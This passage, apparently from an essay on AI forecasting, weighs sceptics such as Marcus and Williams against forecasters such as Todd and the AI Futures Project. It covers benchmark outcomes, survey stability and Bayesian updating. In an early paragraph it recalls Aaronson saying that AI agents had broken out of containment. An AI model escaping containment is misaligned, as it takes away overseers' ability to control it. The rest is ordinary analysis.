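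In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), Scott Aaronson wrote that he had been wrong about how important AI would become. He recalled that in about 2006 he and other sceptical computer scientists used to say they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and solved famous mathematical problems. Both had now happened. He described his position as the sceptical one of 2006, updated for events, and criticised people who name a new requirement each time AI meets the old one. He had changed his mind gradually, beginning with AlphaGo about a decade earlier. The change was in his view of how powerful AI is, not of whether it understands anything.

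### Answers to different questions

In 2025, prominent experts were agreeing that scaling was not enough, while AI was about to overtake most forecasts of its progress. Both could be true because the experts were judging whether one method, making current models larger, would reach the distant goal of AGI. The forecasts concerned near-term results, such as the next year's mathematics scores, which could improve through anything companies tried. Reasoning training made those scores much higher and also helped to prove the critics right about scaling.

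Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His forecasts that summer were more optimistic than those of most of the LEAP panel, but they were still too low.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
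| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He explains that progress sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the older trend and the faster one. By his scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, researchers did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Epoch AI found, however, that forecasters overestimated benchmark scores for 2025. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

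According to Todd, Marcus called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of world-class AI mathematicians "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong about what LLMs would do in mathematics within about a year, though he could still be right that they will not lead to AGI.

### "Responsible AI scepticism"

By November 2026 some sceptics had stopped disputing the record. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible sceptics accept that AI is progressing rapidly. They do not call the models stochastic parrots, deny abilities the models already have, confidently predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall, or assume that human thought depends on something no machine could reproduce.

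Williams doubts the forecast, common among people in AI, that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that those systems will transform the world within years. He thinks each step may be slower or smaller. AI could speed up research without setting off an intelligence explosion, become superhuman in some subjects and not others, and change the economy gradually, as electricity did. He counts Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among the responsible sceptics. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also doubts that self-improvement will lead to such an explosion.

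One of Williams's reasons is that extraordinary events are rare, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. This is a sensible starting point, but the argument is weaker than it used to be. The same reasoning would have counted against AI proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The argument is stronger against forecasts of rapid economic change, because new technologies have repeatedly taken decades to spread and AI has so far had little measurable effect on employment.

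Williams finds none of the sceptics' arguments decisive. He concludes that sceptics must allow that the people they call crazy might be right, and that governments should take that possibility into account. Even if the sceptics are correct about speed and scale, the other side would still have been right about the direction.

### The case that the older critique still stands

A defender of the older critique can reply that Williams gives up too much. Marcus's central claim was about unreliable generalisation, and impressive results do not refute it. Companies did have to add new methods, and Sutskever, who knew those methods well, still named poor generalisation as the main problem. The 2026 models are also strongest where a program can check the answer, as Marcus expected.

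Mitchell's recent work supports the part of this argument about understanding. In 2025 she and her colleagues gave reasoning models simple ARC-type puzzles and asked them to state the rule they had used. On text versions of the puzzles, the best models were about as accurate as people. But their rules relied on surface features more often than people's did, so accuracy alone would have overstated how well they understood the idea behind each puzzle.

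Litt's experience is the best answer to this defence. He too thought the models lacked abilities that a mathematician needs, and he still does. He lost the bet because the models succeeded without some of those abilities. If superhuman knowledge and endless patience can replace some kinds of human understanding, the older critique can be correct about how models work and still be a poor guide to what they will achieve. How much they can replace is an open question in fields where errors are harder to catch than in mathematics and programming.

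### Evidence or mood

Press opinion changed quickly after GPT-5 launched. Marcus wrote that the story had reversed in about a week and that he had gone from villain to hero. His essay on the model drew more than 163,000 views. Journalists learned from the launch that Altman had promised too much, but they learned little about whether AI was still improving.

Researchers seem to have been steadier. The AAAI survey came out five months before GPT-5, so it could not have been a reaction to the model. LEAP asked its panel in the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, how much AI would matter by 2040. On its scale, 8 stands for a technology like electricity and 9 for one like agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74% of the participants who answered both times stayed within one point of their first answer. There was no lasting loss of confidence, though surveys so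 far apart would miss a brief one in August.

Steady opinions are not always good ones, because experts can also react too little. A forecaster's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is:

probability now = s × (probability after a surprise) + (1 − s) × (probability without one)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2040, sees a 30% chance of a surprising advance in the coming year, and would raise the estimate to 60% after one. A year without a surprise should then lower the estimate to about 31%. Over time, revisions should go in both directions. If they nearly always go in one, the forecaster probably expected too few surprises.

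Many AI forecasts fail this test. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of experts it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. One of them, Stephanie Chan, described the same pattern, writing that progress had surprised her every few months, however often she updated her predictions. Such repeated surprise is a sign of reacting too cautiously to evidence rather than following the prevailing mood.

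Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, after rapid progress at Anthropic, according to FutureSearch. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) barely changed its dates. Within a week of METR publishing its estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Until then Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

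They named the measurement that changed their minds, so other people can check their reasoning. They also reported how uncertain it was. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If later measurements fall near the bottom of that range, their next revision should be towards later dates.
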